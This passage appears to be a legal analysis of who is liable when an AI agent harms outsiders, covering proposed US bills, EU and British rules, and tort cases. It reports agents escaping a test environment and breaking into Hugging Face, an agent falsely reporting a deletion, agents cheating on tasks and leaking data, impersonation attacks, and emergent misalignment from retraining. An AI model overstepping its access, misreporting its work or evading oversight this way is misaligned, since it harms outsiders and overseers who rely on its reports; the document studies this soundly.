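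Both claims depend on whether the developer should have expected someone to remove the safeguards. A claimant would have plenty of evidence that it should have. Public model-sharing sites carry many versions labelled "uncensored". The developer may have published measurements of how easily retraining weakens its model's refusals. If its licence forbids users to weaken the safeguards, that suggests the developer saw the danger. If the developer should have expected the removal, the hobbyist's act would be one of the risks that made the release careless, so the developer could not easily argue that it was an unexpected event that broke the chain of causation.

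Foreseeing misuse does not always create liability for it, though. Car makers are not liable for speeding merely because they know some drivers will do it. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe shooting victims a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed guns, partly because the connection between maker and victim was too remote. A model developer would argue that its connection to a stranger harmed by an agent that someone else had retrained and deployed is also too remote.

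The firm might still recover nothing if it had lost only money, because American product liability normally covers only injury and damage to other property. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. But it compensates only individuals, so the firm could not use it either.

### The user of a self-driving car

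British law on self-driving cars already moves liability away from the individual. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car will not be criminally liable for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. A company behind the system will have to answer to the regulator instead. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The government has planned to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

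Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI agents, sorting them into five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user keeps most of the liability. Responsibility starts to move to developers at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement, and developers carry more of the responsibility because they are best placed to prevent harm. Interface also recommends logs of agents' decisions and insurance that pays victims promptly.

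The comparison works well for someone who buys a finished agent and cannot change how it operates, but badly for the hobbyist, who chose the level of autonomy. If turning off approvals moved an agent from level 2 to level 5, an operator could reduce their own liability by supervising less. A court would have to consider who removed the human control as well as how much remained.

The British scheme avoids this problem in two ways that a rule for agents could copy. First, it protects users only when the government has authorised the vehicle as safe enough to drive itself, and nobody has given such approval to an agent with weakened refusals. Second, under the 2018 Act, if someone insured under the policy makes software changes that the policy prohibits, and these directly cause an accident, the insurer may be able to recover from that person what it paid the victim. The victim still gets the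 money quickly, but the person who altered the software can end up bearing the loss. In the hobbyist case, such a rule would compensate the firm in full and leave an insurer to pursue the hobbyist's $20,000.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the suits against OpenAI

The best-known attempts to hold a developer liable for its agents arose from the intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing an experimental model's hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). About 700 of them carried out the attack. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered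 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in a complaint dated 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the legal theory. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or *causes it to be accessed*. LASST relies on California's ban on the autonomy defence to stop the company blaming its agents. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires the plaintiff itself to have been injured. To meet that requirement, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing people about the incident. It wants injunctions and legal costs but no damages.

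The ban on the autonomy defence does not prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The complaint's most useful allegation on that point is that OpenAI took a tool offline on 5 July after agents had seized control of it, and restarted the tests two days later. Agents quickly built a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face followed on 10 and 11 July. If a court accepts these facts, OpenAI's position would resemble that of the warned operator, who saw an agent probe a stranger's server and left the agent running. Even then, knowing that agents had escaped once may not amount to knowing that they would enter another company's computers.

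California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit in the same court on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. It seeks an injunction, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and learned of this attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the intrusion the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The losses of control are good evidence that the attack was foreseeable if they came before it and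 involved similar behaviour.

OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". In response to California, it said the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. In early December 2026, both suits were still at an early stage, and California's was less than three weeks old.

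In both suits, OpenAI trained the model, designed the test and operated the agents, so neither court has to divide responsibility between a developer and a stranger who modified its work. A victory for California would not establish that OpenAI must pay for harm done by someone else's agent. LASST's theory could increase the legal risk for individuals. If running poorly contained agents can amount to "knowingly" causing access, a private operator in California could face the same claim, and the state's computer crime law lets the owner of an affected computer sue for damages.

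### The AI LEAD Act

Two proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one of them, the AI LEAD Act, on 29 September 2025. In the announcement, Hawley compared AI with a toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if a defective one injures their child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

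The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) treats AI systems as products and gives claimants four grounds for holding a developer liable: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous. Strict liability applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care", and it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. It still requires a defect, so a developer would not be liable merely because someone used its model to do harm.

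The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal purposes, so hobbyists count as deployers. It treats deployers differently depending on what they did and whether the developer can pay.

| What the deployer did | Treatment under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|
| Ran the system as supplied, and a solvent developer is in the case | The court must dismiss the deployer on request |
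| Ran the system as supplied, but the developer is insolvent or out of reach | The deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer |
| Made a "substantial modification" | The deployer is liable as a developer |
| Intentionally misused the system, and the misuse was the proximate cause of the harm | The deployer is liable as a developer |

The result in the second row is surprisingly harsh. Someone who downloads a model from an anonymous account and runs it unchanged could be liable for a defect they could not have found. They could seek reimbursement from the developer, but they were liable in the first place because nobody could make the developer pay.

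The third row seems to describe the hobbyist, but the hobbyist's change may not count as a substantial modification. To count, it must alter the system's purpose, function, design or use, and the developer must have neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Many open-weight licences let anyone modify the model, and a court could treat that permission as authorisation. The firm's best argument against the developer is that everyone knew people would weaken the refusals, but this would also be evidence that the hobbyist's change was not a substantial modification. Proving that the change was foreseeable could therefore shift liability from the hobbyist to the developer.

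The hobbyist might still be a developer under the bill's general definition, which includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system for personal use. Building the agent around the model could easily count as designing or coding an AI system. The word "owns" could even include people who never changed the system.

A substantial modification protects the original developer from strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the change. If the hobbyist weakened the refusals but the model had learned to break into computers during its original training, the firm could argue that both the change and the training caused the damage. The exception doesn't apply to claims for careless design or warnings. The bill has no exemption for open-source or unpaid developers.

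It would help victims who have lost only money, since its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". Scott Shambaugh might benefit, but the firm might not, because of what looks like a drafting mistake. The headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and a claimant can be any person, including a company. But the section that creates the right to sue gives it to individuals and to federal and state attorneys general, and does not mention companies.

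The bill has not become law, but it has influenced later drafts. Draft legislation from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has sections on developer and deployer liability under the same headings. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings refer to chatbot harms for which no court had yet found anyone liable.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over what their agents do.

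Strict liability would cover break-ins that happen despite everyone's care. How much it would help when an agent has been modified depends on whom the law treats as the agent's developer. If that is still the original developer after a hobbyist retrains the model, the harmed firm can sue a company that is able to pay. If it is the hobbyist, strict liability falls on someone with $20,000. A rule written for companies could then be strictest for people who build agents at home.

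The Trump administration's position leaves the same question open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But a federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum would not hold AI developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The two positions are compatible when a harm clearly comes from either the developer's mistake or the user's misuse, but the break-in in the hobbyist case could involve both. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who calls it "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to any harm or whether users share the responsibility.

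### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Most arguments for upstream liability assume that the developer keeps some control after release. This is true of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and which users reach over the internet. The developer can look for signs of break-ins, suspend an account and correct a fault for every user at once. It may still see only part of a user's activity if the user switches between providers, as the MJ Rathbun operator did.

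The developer of a downloadable model loses these powers when it publishes the weights. The hobbyist's copy sends no reports back, and there is no account to suspend. A car maker can recall faulty cars, usually with the help of an official register of owners, but a model developer can only publish a corrected version and cannot make anyone delete the old one. People who have deliberately weakened a model's refusals are the least likely to install a version that restores them. Developers could not fulfill a duty to monitor or patch copies on other people's computers. California's legislature accepted this in 2024 when it passed Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of their models that they controlled.

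Many open developers are unpaid volunteers. They write a lot of agent software and many of its plugins, and a single $200,000 judgment could ruin one of them. American product liability law mostly doesn't apply to them, because it covers people in the business of distributing products, but they can still be sued for negligence.

The cost of liability also affects open and hosted developers differently. In the example of 10,000 agents, if courts made the developer pay a tenth of the expected $100 million in harm, it would owe $10 million, or $1,000 per user. A company selling access to a hosted model could add that to its prices. A developer who gives a model away has no price to raise and would probably stop. That would affect researchers and private users, most of whom have harmed no one. Researchers would lose models they can examine and alter, and people who keep their data on their own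 computers would have to send it to a company or go without a model.

These are strong objections to liability for what happens after release, but much weaker ones to liability for the decision to release. A developer who knows that a mistake cannot be corrected later has more reason to be careful before release. It can retrain its own model to refuse less, as the hobbyist did, and measure what the resulting model can do. Some of the most capable open-weight models also come from large companies that benefit commercially from releasing them and can pay for tests that an individual cannot.

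A negligence standard can take account of these differences. A company that releases a powerful model without testing it for hacking ability could be liable, while a volunteer who writes a calendar plugin rarely would be. Under strict liability, a legislature would have to write such distinctions into the law, for example by exempting unpaid developers or models below a certain level of capability.

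A single agent often includes both kinds of software. In the Australian gym incident, OpenClaw's developers could not see what the agent was doing, but Anthropic, which hosted the model, could in principle have blocked the requests. The hobbyist's version uses no hosted model, so nobody upstream could have stopped the break-in while it was happening.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Developers of open tools worry about prison as well as damages, and many have followed the case of Roman Storm, who helped create Tornado Cash. The software pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot easily trace who withdraws what. People used it both for ordinary financial privacy and to hide stolen money. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They alleged that Tornado Cash had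 handled more than $1 billion of criminal proceeds, including money for the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

Storm's defence resembled that of someone who has published a model's weights. The core programs ran on a public blockchain, and since 2020 nobody, including the people who wrote them, had been able to change them or shut them down. Prosecutors replied that Storm and his partners still ran the website through which most people reached the programs, made money from the project, and kept going after learning that criminals were using it.

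On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026, before the judge had ruled on that request, prosecutors sought a second trial in October on the two remaining charges.

The verdict does not make it a crime to publish a tool that others misuse. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the theory that Storm had simply failed to register the business and relied on his knowledge that the money came from crime. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. In a separate case in 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs because nobody could own or control them. That decision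 depended on the meaning of "property" in a sanctions statute, but it shows that a court may treat software beyond its author's control differently from a service that someone still runs.

The comparison with AI is also limited because Storm's conviction rests on a statute about transmitting money, and the federal hacking law has no equivalent offence of running a service that hackers use. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model and has no further involvement therefore seems much safer than Storm. The risk is greater for someone who retrains a model for hacking, rents out access to it, and keeps serving customers after learning what they do with it, because a prosecutor could charge that person with helping customers commit crimes.

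## How predictable harm from a modified agent is

A court will have to decide what the defendant could have expected, whether the firm sues the hobbyist, the developer or both. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the hobbyist's place should have known, and recklessness on what the hobbyist actually realised. Most of the relevant research dates from 2025 and 2026, and its evidence is much firmer for agents with wide access to email and files than for agents with retrained models.

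### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week experiment in early 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent ran day and night on its own isolated virtual machine, with an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where its owner, other people and other agents could message it. The agents could run commands on their machines without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers did not retrain either model, so the experiment is evidence only about the effects of access and instructions.

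Some of the eleven failures mainly harmed the agent's owner. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server.

Other failures affected outsiders. Ash gave someone who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then sent the whole email containing it, along with bank details. A researcher adopted the owner's display name, opened a new private channel and got an agent to delete its own memory files. In a later test using the same trick, Ash emailed its contacts a made-up accusation against a named person. Ash had also published a post naming six of the researchers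 without their consent.

The agents resisted some attacks. They refused to forge a sender's address or tamper with stored emails, and one rejected more than 14 variations of a message containing fake signs of authority. But resistance in one test did not reliably predict resistance in the next. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found a version that worked.

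Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often agents fail. Humans started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask their owners for instructions even when told to act alone. None of the eleven cases involves an agent breaking into an outsider's computer on its own initiative. The study is good evidence that an operator should expect leaks, deletions and false messages when strangers can contact an agent, but it doesn't provide the probability required for the Hand formula and offers little evidence about the break-in in the hobbyist case.

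### Emergent misalignment

Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless, according to earlier research reviewed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026). Researchers have also found that retraining a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Retraining a model on one narrow task can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, as Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws and then asked it about other subjects. Some of its answers recommended violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for wiping out humanity. A version retrained on secure code did not behave like this. The rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*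 (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives it as 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked after seeing that the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Follow-up studies in 2026 differ on how common the effect is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each retrained on a single subject, and found misaligned answers 26.8% of the time for medicine, 27.3% for sports and 34.5% for finance. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), retraining one large open model on risky financial material raised the rate from 0% to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that the effect is far less universal than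 the first results suggested, and cites another study that found a rate well under 1%.

A hobbyist could not easily have looked up the risk for a particular model. Domingues and colleagues retrained eight open-weight models on thirteen sets of examples and scored the change in eight kinds of misbehaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, although the highest-scoring model had also become less capable, which may explain part of its score. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects only in very large models, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict the effect from a model's internal activity before retraining, but few hobbyists could do that.

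Most of these experiments scored written answers, and an agent that gives an alarming answer will not necessarily act on it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) is closer to the hobbyist case. It retrained an open model on examples of tool use and placed it in simulated situations where it could leak information or blackmail someone. Even harmless examples raised the rate of such behaviour to 15.5%, but the same models showed no scheming in other tests.

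Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping earlier would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. This makes it harder for an operator to claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because it suggests that specialists knew of both the danger and a simple precaution.

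But the operator would have had to test the model to know when to stop, and a short test can miss the problem. Domingues and colleagues found that models retrained on insecure code scored zero on the standard eight questions but discriminated more on a longer test. The studies also mostly trained models on flawed code or bad advice, so their percentages do not measure the chance that a model retrained to refuse less will break into a computer.

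### How much depends on the model

Even without retraining, some models are far more likely than others to break rules while doing a job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

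Some of this cheating would harm only the person who wanted the job done. But in one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which could lead to a claim if it happened on a real system.

Hobbyists who want to retrain a model must choose an open one, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for engaging in fraud, though two closed models did worse. A court could treat the choice of model as a precaution and expect an operator to use a safer one if it costs about the same and can do the job. That expectation would be less reasonable for someone who needs to keep data at home if the safer model runs only on a company's computers. No one could have consulted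 these results before December 2026.

Asking an agent whether it behaved well is a weak precaution, and logs of what it did are better evidence than its own summary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that all five leading models in a set of security tests took banned shortcuts. When questioned later, the models called this wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Ash's false report about the deleted secret is a similar problem.

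### From test rates to an agent at home

An agent's 62.8% cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios may differ from its rate on household tasks. The scenarios give the agent something to gain by cheating, and many everyday tasks do not. But an agent at home may run for months and read messages from strangers who want to misuse it.

The chance of a break-in depends heavily on how many tasks the agent does. Suppose the hobbyist's agent does 100 tasks, each with the same independent chance of ending in a break-in. If that chance is about 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least one break-in across all 100 tasks is about 5%. If the hobbyist had first watched the agent do 20 similar tasks, the chance of seeing a break-in would have been only about 1%. The hobbyist would have had to watch nearly 6,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

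An uneventful trial run is weak evidence that an agent is safe. A better test would run the agent on an isolated network and give it an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password for another machine left where the agent can find it. A hobbyist could run dozens of these tests in an evening, and a court might reasonably expect someone who had weakened a model's refusals to run some of them.

Published rates may also be too low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour may go unnoticed before release. The AI Security Institute treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cheating. A published rate also applies only to the model that was tested, so the original model's good score was no longer much of a defence once the hobbyist had retrained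 the model.

### The warnings an operator could have seen

A claimant would probably begin with the agent software's security documentation, because an operator who installed the software had an obvious reason to read it. A warning that the operator had to click through during installation would be better evidence than a page they might never have opened.

General guidance was also available. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Shapira and colleagues matched five entries on the 2025 list, including "excessive agency", to failures in their study. Meta's "Rule of Two", also from 2025, recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of three features: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. The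 hobbyist's agent, with its browser, email and means of payment, had all three.

Official warnings have been broader. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made the identity, authorisation and security of agents priorities for new standards. The *International AI Safety Report*, produced with advisers from more than 30 countries, appeared the same month. These documents help show that the dangers were public, but a court would hardly expect most hobbyists to have read them.

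News stories reach more people and are easier to remember. Yao recounts one from March 2026, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described agents that had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a search of more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared between October 2025 and March 2026, which found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour. That count shows how much anyone could have read about agents misbehaving, but not how often they do, because people are more likely to share strange conversations than dull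 ones.

A warning helps a claimant most when it points to a precaution. The Davos story is a good reason to require approval before an agent commits to payments, but it would be much less useful to a firm whose computers an agent had damaged.

### What each kind of change makes predictable

Someone who rewrites an agent's instructions can read them, and so can easily foresee harm that follows naturally from the wording, as in the MJ Rathbun incident. But the instructions may change after the operator has read them. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later used the document to make Ash remove people from a Discord server. It takes an operator a few minutes to reread the instructions and anything they link to.

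An agent's tools and permissions usually indicate the type of harm it could cause. An agent with an inbox may leak private messages, and one that can run commands may delete files. The evidence of predictable harm is strongest for tools and permissions, and an operator who granted the access would find it very hard to argue that such results were unforeseeable. A break-in follows less directly from giving an agent a browser, but the gym-booking incident made it easier to foresee from August 2026.

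A person who retrains a model to refuse less wants it to do things it would otherwise have refused, and should expect it to do them. If the retrained model uses a stranger's password to break in, and the original model would have refused to, the break-in is a foreseeable result of the retraining.

Emergent misalignment raises a harder problem, because the misbehaviour has no obvious connection to the training. For example, a model retrained only to give financial tips might sabotage a customer's files. Specialists have known since 2025 that this can happen, but many hobbyists haven't heard of it. In English law, an amateur's ignorance is not automatically a defence. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a visitor fell when a door handle fitted by the householder came off in his hand. The Court of Appeal judged the work by the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small domestic job,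 not a professional working under contract, and the householder won. A claimant would argue that retraining a model, like rewiring a house, requires more skill than fitting a door handle.

Anyone who changes the main component of a machine has reason to test it before using it near other people. If a reasonable test would have revealed the problem, skipping that test could be negligent even if the hobbyist had never heard of emergent misalignment. The court may therefore not need to decide whether the hobbyist should have known the research.

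### What this operator knew

All of this evidence concerns what an operator *could* have known, so it would make a negligence claim against an operator who was unaware of the danger much easier. To prove recklessness, though, a prosecutor could use public warnings only as indirect evidence, by asking a jury to infer that someone who followed the news about agents must have realised the danger.

The inference would be stronger if the operator had commented on the gym incident in an online forum, and stronger still if their own agent had done something similar. But knowing that agents sometimes exceed their instructions is different from realising that this one might damage other people's computers. A security professional would find it harder to deny making that connection than a beginner who followed a tutorial.

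Operators have a better argument when the kind of harm was new, not just the way it happened. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned another worker. Nobody at the factory knew that heat could make the cover react this way, and experiments revealed it only after the accident. The Court of Appeal rejected the burned worker's claim, even though a splash from the falling cover would have been foreseeable.

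The argument that a harm was unforeseeable will probably succeed less often with agents than their strange behaviour suggests. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent called Flux that treated its own messages as those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Hardly anyone would have predicted that. But if the files had contained a client's secrets, the harm would have been disclosure of confidential information, one of the most familiar dangers of giving software access to private files.

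### Whether the excuse gets weaker each year

Courts judge defendants by what people knew at the time, so conduct that was once reasonable can later become negligent. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were left paralysed after operations in 1947. The hospital had stored glass containers of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and the disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks. The patients lost because nobody had known of this danger in 1947. Lord Denning refused to look at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", but he said that hospitals that continued the practice after this warning could not complain if they were found negligent.

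The *Agents of Chaos* study was still under way when the MJ Rathbun agent submitted its code on 10 February 2026, so the agent's operator could not have read the results. Someone who gives an agent a blog in December 2026 can read both the study and Scott Shambaugh's account. This makes it much harder than it was in February to argue that nobody could have foreseen a public attack on a stranger.

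*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that because of published incidents, anyone deploying an agent already knows or ought to know that it may take unauthorised and irreversible actions, and that unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. The paper is mainly about company directors and public officials, who have a duty to keep themselves informed. A hobbyist has no comparable duty, but the point about unpredictability still applies, because someone who knows only that agents do unexpected things already has good reason to limit what an agent can access.

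More knowledge can also help defendants by showing that a risk is small. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a ground. Players had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club could foresee such an accident but did not have to guard against so small a risk. Similarly, if reliable tests put the risk from an unmodified agent below 1.25%, the precautions in the hobbyist case would no longer be worth their cost.

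Operators will find it harder each year to claim surprise about leaks, deletions and unauthorised purchases, but they may still have a good argument when an agent causes a kind of harm that no earlier agent has caused. For example, a model with a new ability to find unknown security flaws may cause harm that earlier incidents gave nobody reason to expect.

Public knowledge also counts against the developer, which could have read the same studies before releasing the model, and the firm, which could have read the same news before leaving a known flaw in its system. Yao argues that foreseeing harm in general terms helps establish a duty of care but does not settle how to divide the fault. Even if a court found that all three should have expected a break-in, it would still have to decide how much of the $200,000 each should bear.

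## When a modification shifts responsibility to the modifier

Before a court divides the fault for the break-in, the developer will argue that it should not be in the case because the software that broke into the firm's computers was no longer its product. Makers of presses, forklifts and meat grinders have made this argument in American courts for decades. The EU now has a written rule on the question that covers software.

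### Altered products in American law

The American substantial modification defence goes back to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), which made sellers strictly liable only for products expected to reach the user "without substantial change". Under the defence courts developed from that phrase, a maker escapes liability if someone altered the product after it left the maker and the alteration, not an original defect, caused the injury.

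States disagree about whether a maker is liable for harm from alterations it could have foreseen, and New York's rule favours makers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The same court recognised an exception in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which concerned a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. It allowed the claim to go to trial because evidence suggested the maker had deliberately designed the forklift to work without the guard.

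Arizona's statute gives makers the defence only if the modification was "not reasonably foreseeable". North Carolina's statute protects the maker whenever someone else's alteration was a proximate cause of the harm, unless the alteration followed the maker's instructions or the maker expressly consented to it.

The same retraining could therefore have different results in different states. In Arizona, the firm could defeat the defence by showing that people routinely weaken the refusals of open-weight models. In New York, that evidence would not be enough, and the firm would have to compare the model to the forklift in *Lopez*. The comparison is fairly good if the developer published retraining tools with the weights, but the developer could answer that it meant people to teach the model new subjects, not to remove its safeguards. In North Carolina, a licence that lets anyone modify the model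 might amount to express consent, but one that forbids weakening the safeguards would not.

If the firm sues in ordinary negligence, the developer can make the equivalent argument that the hobbyist's conduct was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a derailed tank car leaked petrol into a street, and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court thought the railway could be liable if he had struck it carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

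Modern courts put less weight on whether the later act was deliberate. Under the Restatement (Third), the main test is whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If the developer was careless to release a model whose refusals anyone could remove, a break-in by someone who removed them is one of those risks. This holds even if the operator wanted the break-in, although a court would then be more willing to excuse the developer. If the developer's only carelessness was a bug in its payment software, the break-in falls outside the risk and the firm's claim against the developer fails.

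### Instructions compared with guards

These cases concern machines, so applying them to agents is extrapolation. New instructions are the hardest change to describe as a modification. OpenClaw reads a text file that its users are supposed to edit, so someone who edits it is using the product as intended. Neither the MJ Rathbun operator nor OpenClaw's developers could plausibly have said that the instruction "don't stand down" had turned OpenClaw into a different product. A developer would do better to argue that a dangerous instruction was misuse, or that the operator's wording was the real cause of the harm.

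New tools are closer to attachments. A developer that publishes a connector for email and payments expects people to connect them, but it may not expect a particular plugin written by a stranger. The developer of the underlying model can also rely on section 5 of the 1998 restatement of product liability. Under that section, a component's maker is liable only if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. A developer that publishes weights and has no contact with the hobbyist who uses them took no part in the integration, but one that helped a customer connect the model to a payment system might have taken a substantial part.

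Retraining a model to refuse less is the closest match to cutting a hole in a safety gate, but the developer's defence would still depend on causation. If the unmodified model would have broken into the firm's system on the same task, the hobbyist altered a guard that would not have prevented the injury, and the defence fails in every state. The simulations the taskforce suggested could test this, and the result may matter more than any argument about what counts as a substantial modification.

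### The EU's rule for modifiers

Under Article 8(2) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, so such a modifier could have to pay even after taking every sensible precaution.

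The rule mostly does not cover hobbyists. It applies only to a modifier who supplies the product or puts it into service, and the Directive defines both as happening "in the course of a commercial activity". Supply counts whether or not anyone pays, and putting a product into service means using it for the first time. A person who retrains a model and runs it at home for private purposes does neither. The result changes if the same person sells the retrained model or uses the agent to run a translation business.

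Januschewsky, an Austrian software developer, advises in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that anyone who rebuilds an open-source project and supplies it to customers should assume they are a manufacturer. Januschewsky also thinks that people who use software only internally do not become manufacturers. That is right for someone who uses a finished product, but less certain for a freelancer who retrains a model and uses it at work, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a person who develops a product for their own use, and first use in a business can count as putting it into service.

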